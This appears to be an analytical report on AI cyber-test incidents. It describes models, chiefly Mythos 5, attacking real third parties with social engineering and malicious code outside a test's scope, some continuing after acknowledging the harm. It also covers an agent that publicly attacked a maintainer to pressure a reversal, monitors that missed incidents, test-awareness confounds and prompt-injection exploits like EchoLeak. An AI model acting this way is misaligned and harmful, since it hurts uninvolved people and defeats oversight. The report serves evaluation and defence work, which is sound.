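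The test conditions contributed to the attacks but didn't make them inevitable. The task had no apparent solution because of a setup error, and the testers hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering, as Cyber Daily reports. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, so the model stayed within bounds in the other 34. Willison therefore seems too quick to find it entirely unsurprising that agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets.

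### Telling the model that the target is real

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known more about the maintainer. When an agent's record gets too long, software replaces it with a summary so the agent can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and removed wording that made real people sound simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information, including that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They continued the run 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, using a simulator to make up the tool results so that nothing reached the internet.

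The extra information changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%).

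Replays like these begin with the attack well under way, so they probably make the model look harder to stop than it would be at the start. Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident show how much this can matter. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The results also depend on how the question is worded. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said a real person would be harmed. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, answers and actions clearly differed only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

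Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 fully simulated scenarios to measure how often models would attack an unrelated third party after failing to solve a hacking exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to the third party | Main reason it gave when it didn't | Said that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
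| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The two zeros have different meanings. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might do worse where an attack is easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually said, correctly, that its tool results were fake.

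Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test, but both explanations could be partly right.

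The results also depend heavily on how testers build the simulation. In Anthropic's re-creation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The institute's figures for the two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, so neither pair of figures is wrong, but they give very different impressions of these models.

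Models sometimes say that they are in a simulation when they aren't. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. They recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence whether or not the model says it is in a simulation.

### Would a grid of techniques have caught this?

The testers asked these models to hack, and the models also targeted people outside the exercise, without any jailbreak or planted instruction. A grid of techniques, channels and attackers' goals doesn't cover this behavior, because every cell requires text from an attacker. A red team could have tested Mythos 5 on every cell without learning that it would target a stranger's project when its own task was impossible.

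The closest technique is scenario framing, which in PIAtlas includes telling a model that it is in a simulation. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents did much the same thing without hostile intent. A red team that found this framing made the model careless about real targets would have provided a useful warning. But the incidents also depended on open internet access and, in at least the institute's case, on a task that the model couldn't solve by permitted means.

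This problem fits better in a list of failure modes. The scenario would be an impossible task with a tempting way out, and the checker would look for any contact with systems outside the exercise. Anthropic admits it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope, but it has since added one. Before its July incident, UK AISI had seen a hint of the problem when a model facing another accidentally unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

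In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Gray Swan chief executive Matt Fredrikson points out that the escapes happened in tests of hacking ability with the guardrails off, rather than in safety tests. Developers who want to find such failures should therefore also read the transcripts of their capability tests.

### What attackers do outside the tests

Planted instructions can work against products that people use. EchoLeak, disclosed in 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. It let an attacker use a prompt injection to extract private data without the victim clicking on anything. Damianakis and Psounis list it among the working exploits that vendors have confirmed, along with one that let attackers run code through GitHub Copilot. These flaws show that AgentDojo's threat model is realistic.

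Planted instructions are rare on the web but appear in every AgentDojo attack scenario. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 planted instructions, or roughly one per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, an assistant that opened 100 random pages a day would meet one about every three years, but 10,000 such assistants would together meet about ten a day. Damianakis and Psounis also cite Google's finding that malicious planted instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

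Real agents don't open pages at random, and an attacker can email a chosen victim directly, so these numbers are only a starting point for estimating exposure. A scan also misses instructions it doesn't recognise.

It is harder to say whether benchmarks contain the right kinds of attack. The filters in the LLMail-Inject contest influenced what people tried, and many of the real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis classified depended mainly on how the attack was delivered. The scan's total of planted instructions doesn't show which techniques they use or whether any agent obeyed them. For now, testers have better reason to add realistic delivery channels than to copy the contest's mix of techniques.

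### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside assessment of how much a developer can conclude from its tests and monitoring. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

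METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, the reassuring conclusion could stop being true as models improve, even if their test results stay the same.

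Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Its assessment of the four incidents says that it found no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits, and that building tests that represent real use is an unsolved problem. It has also given METR wide access to investigate the incidents. But it considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, and it expects its product safeguards to help if it does occur.

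A case from real use weakens the first of these arguments a little. Anthropic itself describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code, in order to get the decision reversed. Nobody had set the agent a hacking exercise. A single case doesn't show how common such behavior is, and the harm was much smaller than that of a break-in.

### Bringing tests closer to use

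Replaying real transcripts makes a test more realistic because the agent starts with the long, messy history of an actual task. Testers can also change one fact at a time, as both investigations did. The main weakness is that testers still have to simulate whatever happens next. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often recognised the simulation. Replays also start from failures that somebody has already noticed. Developers could use the same method on ordinary transcripts by adding a planted instruction to a real task, then running the task with and without a hint that it is a test. A large difference between the two results would be a reason to distrust the measured rate.

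Testing the finished product shows what its safeguards add. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, while the classifiers in Claude Code's Auto Mode would have blocked two of them. A weakness in the model can still reappear if a classifier fails.

A realistic test can also be dangerous. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it argues that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. But isolation leaves clues that the agent is in a test. In a sandbox experiment summarised in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent identified the institute by name despite measures meant to prevent this. A reasonable compromise for an email assistant is to run the real product, but have it send to and receive from only accounts that the testers own.

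Monitoring after release covers real tasks and users, but it can fail in the cases where it matters most. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that no one was at risk. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, although most of the systems that Microsoft attacked couldn't detect a contaminated session. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

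Monitoring alone can't measure an attack success rate either, because attacks the monitor misses aren't counted as attempts or successes. A company could get a better estimate by planting harmless instructions in real mailboxes, with the users' permission. It would then know how many the assistant read, how many it followed and how many the monitor detected.
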